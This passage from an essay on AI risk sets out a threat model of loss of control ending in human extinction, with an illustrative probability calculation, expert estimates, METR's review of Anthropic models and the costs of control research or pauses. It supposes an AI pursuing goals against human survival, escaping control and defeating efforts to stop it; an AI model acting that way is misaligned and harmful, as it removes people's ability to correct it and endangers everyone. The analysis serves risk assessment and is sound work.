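Repeating experiments and reviewing code would take staff time and computing power even if no model ever misbehaved, but that modest effort is worthwhile because it protects the evidence behind every other safety claim. Refusing to use AI for safety research would be a much worse mistake, because safety research would fall further behind other AI research.

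### Loss of control ending in extinction

The third threat model requires a system far more capable than today's. That system would have to pursue goals that conflict with human survival, escape control, defeat attempts to stop it, and then kill everyone or destroy what people need to live.

Someone might dismiss this by multiplying. If each of these five steps, counting the building of the system as the first, had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 1 in 100,000. But, as with the safeguards in a flu laboratory, the steps depend on one another: a system capable enough to escape control is also more likely to defeat attempts to stop it. If the last three steps each had an even chance once the first two had happened, the result would be

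0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1 in 800.

These inputs are invented, and the real ones are in dispute. The estimates AI Impacts collected in 2023 range from about 1 percent, given by two researchers who call themselves AI optimists, to near certainty, given by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

For current models, the inability argument is fairly convincing. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and the most serious attack in the AISI incident failed because one software maintainer was careful. Someone deciding whether to release such a model can reasonably set extinction aside for a limited time. The argument can't justify dismissing the danger from future systems, because it relies on models lacking abilities that companies are trying to build, and none of the other grounds justifies dismissing that danger either.

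Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be a good reason to reconsider a dismissal, since that would shorten every safety margin. Such evidence may already exist. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

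The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Research on controlling AI, outside inspections and plans for an emergency halt would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI, and most of this work would also help against lesser dangers. A pause of a year or two would delay benefits such as new medicines, and some people would die waiting for them. A permanent ban would give up those benefits entirely, and governments might have to police computing everywhere to enforce it. The evidence is strong enough to justify taking the first set of measures now and preparing for a pause in case the warning signs get worse.
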